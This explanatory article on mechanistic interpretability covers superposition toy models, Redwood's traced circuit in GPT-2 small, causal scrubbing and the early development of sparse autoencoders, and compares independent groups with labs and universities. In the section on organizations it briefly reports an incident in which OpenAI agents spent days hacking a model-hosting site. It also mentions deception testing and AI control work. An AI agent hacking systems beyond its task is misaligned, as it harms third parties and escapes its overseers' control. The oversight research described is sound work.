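# What independent interpretability organizations have contributed, compared with frontier labs and universities

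## What interpretability research is and who does it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behavior from its internal workings. Engineers design a training process, but the process itself adjusts the network's millions or billions of numbers until it performs well, so the finished network can translate a sentence or write a program without anyone knowing how. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models (including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), study their own systems. University groups mostly study models that others have released. Since about 2022, independent startups and nonprofits have also done a good deal of the work. How much they have added is hard to determine, partly because the same people often work at all three kinds of organization over time.

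*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets a demanding standard for understanding a network. Knowledge of its mechanisms must let researchers predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve a practical goal such as controlling it more precisely. The word "mechanistic" distinguishes this work from two older traditions. One builds models simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees, and the other explains single decisions by measuring which parts of the input mattered. Mechanistic researchers study how a network solves a whole class of problems. The answers can be strange. For example, one small network learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using Fourier transforms, and researchers recognized the method only in retrospect.

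### Three concepts in two neurons

A network small enough to work out by hand shows most of the basic ideas. Its input is a list of three numbers, one each for cats, rain and money: 1 if a sentence mentions the concept, 0 if not. The network has to squeeze the list through two neurons, units that each hold a single number, and then rebuild it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from Anthropic and Harvard, trained networks of this design:

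h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the input, h is the pair of neuron values, and x′ is the rebuilt list. W is a two-by-three grid of numbers, Wᵀ is the same grid with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of three offsets. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. W and b are the parameters, which are set during training and then stay fixed. The values in h are activations, which the network computes anew for each input.

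Two neurons seem to have room for two concepts. The network could give one to cats and one to rain, and drop money. But it could also give each concept a direction in the plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart and the offsets at zero:

| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Rebuilt list (cats, rain, money) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Rain | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
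| Money | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Cats and rain | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Each concept comes back perfectly when it is present alone. When only rain is present, for example, the raw result is −0.5 for cats, 1 for rain and −0.5 for money, and ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. A direction that represents a concept in this way is called a feature, and storing more features than there are neurons is called superposition. The drawback is interference. Two concepts present together each come back at half strength, and all three together cancel out.

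So the triangle works better when concepts rarely occur together. If each concept appears independently in one input out of a hundred, the triangle's average squared error is about 0.00015, against 0.01 for the network that drops money. The two errors are equal when each concept appears in about 46 percent of inputs. Elhage and colleagues saw a similar change in trained networks. Given five features and two dimensions, a network kept the two most important features at right angles and ignored the rest when all five were common, but stored extra features when they were rare. A version without the ReLU never stored extra features. They warned that it was very unclear how far this carries over to real networks, so superposition remains a hypothesis for large models.

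If this hypothesis is right, reading neurons one at a time can mislead. Neuron 1 has the value −0.5 for both rain and money, so you can't tell from that value which one is present. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. They have therefore put much of their effort into recovering the hidden directions, mainly with sparse autoencoders, which are small added networks that learn a long list of candidate features.

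Explaining a network requires knowing how its features connect as well as what they are. *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, proposed in 2020 that interpretable circuits link a network's features. A circuit is the set of internal parts, and the connections between them, that produces a given behavior. In the toy network, the circuit for rain runs from the rain input through both neurons to the rain output. *Zoom In* also made a bolder claim, called universality, that similar features and circuits appear in different models. If that is true, findings from a small public model may also apply to a large private one, which matters a great deal to researchers outside the labs.

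Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means removing or replacing a part and checking whether the behavior changes. Setting neuron 2 to zero doesn't affect cats, but rain comes back as 0.25 rain and 0.25 money, so neuron 2 evidently carries the difference between rain and money. Erasing the rain direction also affects cats because the directions overlap, and a sentence that mentions only cats comes back at 0.75 instead of 1. An ablation can show that a part matters without showing that its only function is the one a researcher assigned to it.

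The same caution applies to real models. A reader commenting on the launch announcement of Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds tools for inspecting AI systems, described asking a Llama model how many r's are in "berry". The model answered zero. Transluce's interface showed active groups of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" abbreviates rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, the model answered two, but one prompt can't show that the rupee explanation is correct.

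### What each kind of organization has

Staff at a frontier lab can examine a model's internals during training, months before anyone else may use it, and they have the computing power to run large experiments on it. The lab also decides what outsiders learn. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that began as a group of volunteers trying to replicate GPT-3 in the open, attributes the labs' dominance of large-scale research to high costs and unusual skills. Access to unfinished models may matter as much. In September 2026 Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, argued that tests of finished models could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents spent several days hacking a site that hosts AI models. Apollo said the trouble arose much earlier in development and proposed placing evaluators inside labs with the access of employees. In November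 it announced a four-month pilot at OpenAI with six evaluators, though such access still depends on the lab's consent.

At universities, a tenured professor can spend a decade on an unfashionable question, and peer reviewers catch some errors before publication. But doctoral students take their skills with them when they graduate, and few university groups could afford to train a large language model.

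An independent organization is a startup or nonprofit with its own staff and research program that is neither a frontier lab nor a university, regardless of who funds it. Its advantage is a full-time team that can choose an unusual subject and keep working on it. In 2023, Timaeus set out to apply singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to neural networks. By its own account, it was not clear at the time that anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities at sufficient scale. Simplex, founded by a physicist and a neuroscientist, looks in activations for geometric patterns predicted by a theory of belief updating. A lab with a release schedule might have struggled to justify either project.

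Funding is the weakness of independent organizations. By July 2022, Redwood Research had received over $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $1.3 million from another grantmaker, according to EA Forum, a discussion site with reference pages on such groups. Apollo began with a grant of $1,535,480, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023). In a review of its first year, Apollo Research (2024) counted seven philanthropic funders and two commercial contracts, and complained that fundraising had taken its leaders away from research. Apollo also lost some of the people it wanted to industry because it could not make offers fast enough or match the salaries. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models, also depends on grants. Its *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (January 2025 version) rules out advertising and mentions no plan to earn money.

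Investors can supply far more money than donors. Conjecture (2022) chose to be a for-profit company with products because its founders thought this would let them scale quickly while keeping control. Goodfire, founded in 2024 according to Contrary Research, raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, as it announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. That round is about fourteen times what Redwood had received from its two funders by mid-2022. But investors expect a return, and customers have their own needs. Transluce argues in *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI* that donations let it put the public interest first "even when commercial incentives diverge".

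Simplex is a borderline case of an independent organization. Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, described it as a grantee of the Astera Institute, a private foundation, but Simplex's 2026 job notice, *Research Scientist*, is for employment with Astera itself. Simplex still has its own team and program, so it counts as independent. Astera's endowment exceeds $3 billion, however, so Simplex hardly shares Apollo's early worries about funding.

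| Organization | Start | Legal form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | July 2020 | Online volunteer group, then a nonprofit from early 2023 | Open models, data and tools; how models learn |
| Redwood Research | By August 2021 | Nonprofit | Now mainly AI control: safeguards that hold even if a model works against its developers |
| Conjecture | Announced April 2022 | For-profit company | Alignment, including interpretability for very large models |
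| Apollo Research | May 2023 | Project under a fiscal sponsor, then a public benefit corporation from 2026 | Tests for deception; interpretability |
| Decode Research | 2023 (launch of Neuronpedia) | Project under a fiscal sponsor | Runs Neuronpedia |
| Timaeus | Announced October 2023 | Nonprofit | Singular learning theory; how structure develops during training |
| Simplex | 2024 | Team within a private foundation | Geometry of what models represent |
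| Goodfire | 2024 | Public benefit corporation | Interpretability for understanding and designing models |
| Transluce | October 2024 | Nonprofit | Automated, open tools for inspecting models |

A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that lends a project its legal status and handles its money. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Apollo Research (2026) said it changed its legal form because it expected demand for its work to be hard to meet at scale as a nonprofit.

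### The problem of credit

Sharkey and colleagues' review shows how hard it is to say who did what. Of its 29 authors, the title page lists 15 at independent organizations (six of them at Apollo), nine at universities and five at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. One of the Anthropic authors did the work before joining, according to a footnote. Apollo organized the review and assembled the text on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, but the ideas should not be credited to Apollo alone.

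Some people hold two posts. Jacob Steinhardt, the chief executive of Transluce, is also an associate professor at Berkeley, according to SCAI's biography *Jacob Steinhardt*. MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann, Jacob Steinhardt* lists Transluce's other founder, Sarah Schwettmann, as a research scientist at MIT as well. Goodfire's staff includes professors on leave and founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so some of its expertise comes from those labs. EleutherAI does most of its work on its Discord server, where employees, volunteers and outside collaborators mix with little distinction between them.

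Training programs make these groups even harder to separate. MATS is a nonprofit that pairs newcomers with established mentors, including the founders of Transluce and Simplex. Its fellowships have supported 446 researchers, according to Kidd, who co-leads it. Apollo's Lee Sharkey supervised MATS scholars on one of the best-known early papers on sparse autoencoders, which Apollo lists among its own first-year publications. Labs also help independent projects. Neuronpedia started in 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 Small, and Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, credits data and code from OpenAI for that first version.

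A reasonable first rule is to credit work according to the researchers' affiliations at the time, and to count joint work as joint. This rule does not measure how much a contribution was worth, but four questions are useful for judging that.

1. Who had the idea first? Publication dates are an imperfect guide, and not only because labs keep secrets. Conjecture's policy was non-disclosure by default, and Apollo withheld its interpretability work for six months for fear of speeding up AI capabilities, then found that doing without outside feedback had cost more than it expected. Ideas also have older roots. Elhage and colleagues said plainly that superposition was not new and pointed to earlier work in mathematics and neuroscience.

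2. What resources did it need? Anyone with a laptop can train the toy network above. A study of an unreleased model needs a lab's permission. Where the materials were open to all, an independent group's contribution may lie in having picked a question that others had passed over.

3. Who used it afterwards? EleutherAI reports more than 100 million downloads of its models, but a download is weak evidence that anyone learned something. It says more when a rival group builds on a method, or a lab adopts it for its own models.

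4. Did it hold up? The best evidence is a test by people with no stake in the answer. Failing that, an organization's candor about its own failures is worth something. Apollo spent about nine months building a new interpretability framework and a technique to go with it, the Local Interaction Basis, and then published results that it called mostly negative. It blamed itself in part for moving to large models before it was sure of the toy ones.

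## Redwood Research: a traced circuit and a test for explanations

In 2022 the nonprofit Redwood Research traced a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI had released to the public in 2019. Also in 2022, Redwood devised a general method for testing explanations of networks, which it tried out on even smaller networks. Redwood did not need a lab's permission for either project, and both became reference points for later work.

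### How GPT-2 small picks a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. A simple procedure solves it by listing the names so far, crossing out any that occurs twice, and outputting the one left. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time.

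GPT-2 small splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Twelve layers add to these lists in turn. Every layer contains a block of neurons that works on each token separately, and twelve attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head is said to attend to the tokens it takes information from. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that do most of the work and sorted them into seven classes:

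| Class of head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | The word after the first "John" | Copies information about "John" onto that word |
| Duplicate token | The second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | The second "John" | Produces the same signal by another route, using the copy that the previous token heads made |
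| S-inhibition (S for subject) | The final "to" | Attends to the second "John" and steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | The final "to" | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | The final "to" | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | The final "to" | Takes over the copying if the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and the position has the larger effect. So the model works partly with pointers, which mark the place in the sentence that later heads should avoid. The negative name movers are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues speculated that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit the penalty for mistakes.

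### Working backward from the answer

The team found these heads with path patching, a technique they introduced that generalizes earlier work on causal effects in language models. They measured success by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John", and it averaged 3.56.

To test one head, they ran the model on the Mary and John sentence and on the same sentence with three unrelated names. They then repeated the first run, but replaced the head's activation along its direct path to the output with its activation from the three-name sentence. All other heads kept their original values. If the logit difference fell sharply, the head had been contributing directly to that difference.

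Only a few heads passed this first test. Substituting three of them, the name movers, caused a large drop in the logit difference. To check that these heads copy names, the team fed them names directly and looked at which words they promoted. The right name was among the top five words more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Substituting two other heads, the negative name movers, raised the logit difference.

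Next the team looked for what determines where the three name movers attend. They patched only the paths into that part of the heads' computation and found four S-inhibition heads. Without the signal from these four, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The team then traced the circuit back one more step to the duplicate token and induction heads, and another step to the previous token heads.

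The researchers were surprised to find that knocking out all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5 percent. Other heads had taken over the copying. They suspected this was due to dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so rewards having spares. Whatever the cause, this backup behavior seriously complicates ablation in general, since removing an important part may change very little.

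### How complete was the explanation?

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria. One was faithfulness, meaning whether the circuit can do the task alone. To test this, they replaced the activation of every head outside the circuit with that head's average activation on three-name sentences, and the circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's logit difference.

A circuit is complete if removing the same heads from it and from the full model affects both equally. This held when the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But a search for the most damaging sets found some that left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, nearly the whole of the original 3.56. Components outside the 26 heads could evidently still perform much of the task.

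A circuit is minimal if every head in it is needed. Each head accounted for at least 1 percent of the logit difference in some setting, though a few accounted for little more.

The team also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative heads, among others. It came within 0.1 of the full model, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head version. Yet removing random sets of heads easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has captured everything.

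If GPT-2 small rules out the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating both names should cause errors. When the team added the sentence "Mary had a good day" before John's gift, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. With an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4 percent. The team conceded that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit. They also did not explain the model's blocks of neurons, although the model could not do the task without the ones after the first layer.

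Nanda, who had given feedback on the paper, called the result "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model" in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*. The circuit became standard teaching material. Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery*, a university course page, covers it and lists Wang as a Harvard freshman who did the work at Redwood. All five authors were at Redwood, and one of them, Jacob Steinhardt, was also at Berkeley. The study seems to have required much more patience than computing power. Redwood has not always received credit for the circuit, however. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes it with the usual names for its heads but credits it to Anthropic.

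### Causal scrubbing

Ablation reveals little about what information a head carries. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing, which also tests claims about that information. The eight Redwood researchers credited the circuit project as a strong inspiration, along with unpublished ideas from ARC, another nonprofit. They reasoned that any explanation of a network implies which activations are interchangeable. If a part only checks whether a number is greater than 3, its activation for 5 should work just as well when the number is 8. Causal scrubbing randomly makes all the swaps an explanation allows and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

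For example, suppose a network reads two dice and should answer yes if at least one shows more than 3. Part A checks the first die, part B checks the second, and the network answers yes if either check succeeds. For the roll (5, 2), the correct hypothesis says that A's activation can be replaced with its activation from any roll whose first die is above 3, such as (6, 1), and B's with its activation from any roll whose second die is 3 or less. The network still answers yes after both replacements.

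Now suppose a researcher wrongly believes that A checks whether the first die is odd. For the roll (5, 2), A's activation may then come from (1, 6), because 5 and 1 are both odd. A's check now fails, B's check fails as before, and the network wrongly answers no. Averaged over all rolls, with the hypothesis about B correct throughout, the results are:

| Hypothesis about part A | Wrong answers after swapping | Score |
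|---|---|---|
| It checks for a number above 3 | 0% | 100% |
| It checks for an odd number | 22.2% | 41% |
| It does not matter | 25% | 33% |
| Baseline: right answers shuffled among the rolls | 37.5% | 0% |

The score is the share of the original network's advantage over the baseline that remains after the swaps. This example measures that advantage in errors, but Redwood normally used loss, the penalty that a network is trained to reduce. The odd-number hypothesis is false but still scores 41 percent, because part B keeps working and odd numbers on a die are a little more likely to be low.

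Chan and colleagues tried the method on two networks. One was a small two-layer language model with induction heads, which continue repeated patterns and which Anthropic researchers had described in 2021. If a text has mentioned "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", then at the next "urs" an induction head finds the token that followed last time and copies "ley". The standard account describes which information the head uses at each stage. Tested separately, the part about what the head copies scored 90 percent, the part about how it recognizes the right earlier token scored 79 percent, and the part about what it searches for scored 51 percent. All three together scored 35 percent.

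So the standard account left out a lot, at least for this small model. Several people who wrote Anthropic's paper on induction heads had guessed roughly that score when Redwood described the experiment, so they evidently knew the account was simplified. Redwood then improved it by adding that the heads used the last three tokens, including the current one, and drew on several heads in the first layer. This version scored 86 percent, and special treatment for quotation marks and a few common words raised the score to 89 percent.

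The other network judges whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. Redwood's explanation from earlier work was that two heads check that there are as many opening as closing parentheses, and a third checks that no parenthesis is left unmatched along the way. This explanation scored 88 percent. The two counting heads also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis, and adding this to the explanation raised the score to 93 percent. Chan and colleagues admitted that they could not have known from the 88 percent alone that anything was missing.

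When Chan and colleagues specified in more detail how the heads get their information, the combined explanation's score fell to 72 percent. The network's accuracy under the swaps was 82 percent, down from 99.99 percent, compared with 61 percent for the shuffled baseline. Splitting one head's input into separately swapped pieces should have lowered the score, because it makes a hypothesis more demanding, but the score rose from 77 to 84 percent. Mixing pieces from different strings had diluted a misleading signal, and they concluded that the higher score was not legitimate.

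### What the scores mean

Redwood said from the start that a false explanation could pass causal scrubbing. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) showed how easily this could happen, using small programs whose workings they knew exactly. Redwood gave them code and computing resources. The method did well in one respect, giving worse scores to worse descriptions when they described a sum of four digits in all 24 possible orders.

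Causal scrubbing failed on a program that adds up a list but always gives an answer 2 too high. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1. The false hypothesis was that the program ignores this number, so the test could swap it freely. The swap cancels the error a quarter of the time, doubles it to 4 a quarter of the time, and otherwise leaves it at 2. The average error is still exactly 2, so the false hypothesis scores 100 percent. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* calls this problem "cancellation" and warns that it is more likely when a model already performs badly.

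A causal scrubbing co-author replied in the discussion below the post that the method derives a strong prediction from a hypothesis, and that false hypotheses sometimes lead to true predictions. The co-author regretted that Redwood had presented the method as a test of hypotheses. A possible fix is to let an adversary choose the permitted swaps that make the hypothesis look worst, and one of the critics agreed that this would deal with the main examples. Redwood had considered adversaries before, but had not solved the case where the two sides divide the network in incompatible ways.

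Another commenter wanted to compare the network's outputs before and after the swaps on each input, so that gains and losses could not cancel out. The reply was that some differences are only noise, which an explanation doesn't need to account for. The commenter answered that a mechanism with no net effect on one set of inputs may be crucial on another. The commenter's argument seems stronger if the aim is to predict how a model will behave in new situations, which is a large part of why people want explanations.

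Even without cancellation, it was unclear how to interpret a middling score. Chan and colleagues wrote that scores "are not obviously good or bad, only better or worse relative to others", and the Redwood author in the discussion was still unsure how much such a score should count against a hypothesis. In the dice example, a claim that is wrong about part A still scores 41 percent.

Chan and colleagues also recommended judging explanations by their uses, such as predicting behavior on unfamiliar inputs. That standard has proved hard to meet. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic and its fellows program, tested whether AI agents could predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

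### The university precedent

Other researchers tested high-level explanations by swapping activations before Redwood did. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this approach, called causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and others had applied to language models from 2020 on. A researcher writes the explanation as a small program and matches its variables to parts of the network, then makes the same swap in both and checks whether they give the same answer. In the dice example, replacing the first die's check on (5, 2) with its value from (1, 1) changes the program's answer to no, and the network's answer should change too if the explanation is correct.

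Causal scrubbing makes as many permitted swaps as it can and checks only whether the network still performs, without using the program's answer. That is a real difference, but the basic idea came from the university researchers. Redwood's circuit paper cited them, but the related-work section on causal scrubbing did not. Geiger (2025) has since described path patching, causal scrubbing and circuit analysis in the common language of causal abstraction. Redwood's contribution looks more like a demanding variant, tried out in detail on real networks, than a new principle.

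### Automated searches and unstable circuits

Tracing 26 heads by hand took a lot of work, and researchers soon automated it. Arthur Conmy, one of the circuit's discoverers, led the work on a 2023 program called ACDC. It starts with all the connections in a network and repeatedly removes those that affect the output least (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026). Later methods estimate the effect of many connections at once, which is much faster than testing each one.

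Automation made it easy to trace the same behavior repeatedly, and the resulting circuits vary. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five of EleutherAI's Pythia models. They varied how common the words in the prompts were and repeated each extraction three times. The circuits had different connections but seemed to do the same thing, and circuits found with rare words also worked on common ones. In every model but the smallest, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99 percent of their performance. ACDC apparently finds one of many adequate circuits, partly by chance.

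They also found that the usual way of scoring circuits inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Most studies keep all of a selected part's outgoing connections, including those the search discarded. Wang and colleagues also kept whole heads, so their 87 percent figure might be lower under a stricter test.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also questioned whether circuits are specific to their tasks. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including indirect object identification, in five models. When they built circuits from attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, a typical example shared 88.6 percent of its circuit with the task's common core. But with one search method, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. Circuits built from single neurons were much more specific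 to their tasks, but typically only 3.9 percent of an example's circuit recurred across the task. The circuits that two search methods found for the same task were also less alike than the circuits that one method found for two different tasks.

These results don't refute the 2022 circuit, because Wang and colleagues left out the blocks of neurons that produced most of the overlap between tasks, and they tied each head to a particular place in the sentence. Other findings about the circuit are mixed. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues' review of earlier work, one group found consistent circuits for the task across Pythia models of different sizes. Another, which included Adrià Garriga-Alonso of the causal scrubbing team, found that the GPT-2 circuit can fail on ordinary inputs. A third found that circuits traced separately for each prompt fall into families. In 2025, researchers listed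 every candidate explanation of some toy networks and found that several different ones could pass the field's tests at once.

It is therefore safer to call the 26 heads one circuit for the task than the only circuit. They are still a useful reference. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task and model because the answers are easy to score and there is an existing account to compare with. For new circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections that most runs select.

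## Sparse autoencoders: from small groups to the frontier labs

Redwood's account of GPT-2 small did not explain the model's blocks of neurons, where superposition may mix many concepts into each neuron. Between September 2022 and October 2023, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) emerged as a way to separate these concepts. Conjecture published an early test of it, a loose team of independent researchers applied it to public language models, and Anthropic used it to study one small model in depth. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI scaled it up to their commercial models. Universities had worked on most of the ingredients for years, and Anthropic was already trying a similar method when Conjecture published, so the idea did not simply pass from outsiders to the labs.

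### Recovering three concepts from two neurons

In their September 2022 toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues suggested three ways to deal with superposition: training models without it, searching an ordinary trained model for its hidden feature directions, or combining the two. The search was already a familiar problem, known as dictionary learning in computer science and sparse coding in neuroscience.

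In the toy network for cats, rain and money, the search is hard because a researcher who sees only the two neuron values has to work out three concept values from them, and infinitely many combinations fit. The problem becomes manageable only if most concepts are absent most of the time, because the researcher can then look for an explanation that uses few features.

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activations h into a list f, with one number for each candidate feature. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

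f = ReLU(E(h − c) + b)

h′ = Df + c

E and D are grids of numbers, and b and c are lists of offsets. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form the dictionary, which usually has more features than the network has neurons. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the following loss, averaged over many activations:

loss = |h − h′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when features are active. The researcher chooses λ, the strength of the penalty. Each column of D must have length 1, or the SAE could avoid the penalty by combining long columns with tiny values of f.

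Suppose λ is 0.1 and the toy network has just read a sentence about rain, so that its two neurons hold −0.5 and 0.87. The table compares four ways of rebuilding these values:

| Features used | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two features that point along the neurons, at 0.5 and 0.87 | 0 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| One feature in the rain direction, at 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
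| One feature in the rain direction, at 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.095 | 0.0975 |

The second and third options both rebuild the activations perfectly, so the rain direction is better only because its penalty is lower. No other dictionary could rebuild them perfectly with a lower penalty, for the same reason that no detour is shorter than a straight line.

The last row shows a flaw in the method. Slightly understating rain reduces the penalty more than it increases the error, so the SAE tends to produce values that are too low. If λ were 2, a value of zero would minimize the total of error and penalty, and the rain feature would never activate.

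### Conjecture's test on known features

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested the method on artificial data in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They picked 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as the features, and made each artificial activation by adding up an average of about five of them. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They trained the SAE on only the sums to see whether it could recover the original directions.

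To score the result, the team matched each true feature with the most similar learned feature and averaged the similarities, so a score of 1 meant perfect recovery. With suitable settings, the SAE recovered almost all the features. This slightly surprised the team, because an SAE could have achieved a low error with the wrong directions. Any λ from about 0.03 to 0.3 worked, as did dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary.

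Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the team also looked for indirect signs of success. For example, a dictionary that is too large should contain "dead" features that never activate, and two dictionaries that have both found the true features should agree. These signs were useful on the artificial data. But on a six-layer language model the team had trained, even the largest dictionaries had no dead features, and dictionaries of different sizes often disagreed.

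The team took the lack of dead features as very weak evidence that the model had more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions. They warned that, if so, an SAE for one of the largest models might cost more to train than the model itself. They found the idea of building models without superposition increasingly attractive.

In a later comment on the report, Sharkey regretted giving the 100,000 figure, which many people had taken too seriously, and strongly suspected that the SAEs had needed more training. The team had also divided the penalty by the dictionary size, which made good settings harder to find. Even so, Sharkey thought the outcome partly justified Conjecture's practice of publishing quick, rough results, which was evidently an exception to its policy of non-disclosure by default.

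### Public models on a small budget

In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied the method to real language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The five researchers included Sharkey, by then at Apollo, and others listed EleutherAI, MATS and a Bristol AI safety group as their affiliations. The team studied two of EleutherAI's small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, focusing mainly on the residual stream, the model's running list of numbers for each token.

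The project needed little computing power. Each SAE trained on 5 to 50 million activations, which took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. CoreWeave, a cloud company, supplied EleutherAI's computing resources, and two of the researchers had grants. OpenAI, a frontier lab, supported this independent work with free use of its models.

The team used those models to measure how interpretable the features were, with a method OpenAI had published earlier that year. GPT-4 read passages in which a feature was active and described what they had in common. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activations on other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

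On average, SAE features scored higher than single dimensions of the residual stream, random directions and directions found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage was large in early layers but minimal in the last one. Scores also varied a lot between features. Among the first five features in one dictionary, one for the number 5 scored 0.57, while one that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

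The team also edited the features to test whether the model uses them, since high scores don't prove that it does. They returned to Redwood's task of choosing the right name and replaced feature values with values from a sentence containing a different name. Changing the model's predictions took fewer replacements than with principal component analysis, a standard method. In another test, removing a feature that responded to apostrophes mainly lowered the score of "s" as the next token, as one would expect.

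The dictionaries still lost a good deal of information. When the team replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so the model had become much less certain. The team also found no natural best setting for λ, because accuracy fell smoothly as sparsity rose. They took this as some evidence that activations have no single correct decomposition. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) published the work at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

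### One layer in great detail

On October 4, 2023, 24 Anthropic researchers published *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). It was much longer than Cunningham and colleagues' paper and examined a much simpler language model, with one layer and 512 neurons. The researchers trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham and colleagues had used, and found that more data made the features look sharper. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they mostly analyzed one with 4,096.

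Anthropic had also tried to build models without superposition, an approach that had begun to interest Conjecture. It trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but individual neurons still responded to multiple unrelated concepts. Bricken and colleagues explained this with an example in which a model has one neuron, either on or off, and four equally common concepts are each followed by a different token. If the neuron turns on for only one concept, the model predicts that concept's token perfectly but otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for two concepts, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, which lowers the loss to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors this neuron even though it is harder to interpret.

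The SAEs found features that were almost impossible to see by looking at single neurons. One responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98 percent of those on which it was strongly active. The neuron that matched this feature best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. When the team held features at high values, the model generated text that fitted the team's interpretations of those features.

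To check whether typical features were also interpretable, one of the researchers scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons, which meant that the scorer could not guess what the median neuron represented. The sample was small and the scorer belonged to the team, but features also did better in an automated test. Using only written descriptions, Anthropic's Claude was right 74 percent of the time when picking out the tokens that a feature promoted, compared with 58 percent for neurons and 50 percent for guessing.

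Larger dictionaries divided features into finer ones. In a dictionary of 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a dictionary of 4,096, three did, and one of them responded more strongly to base64 that encoded ordinary text. One of the larger dictionaries even had more than a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics and mathematics.

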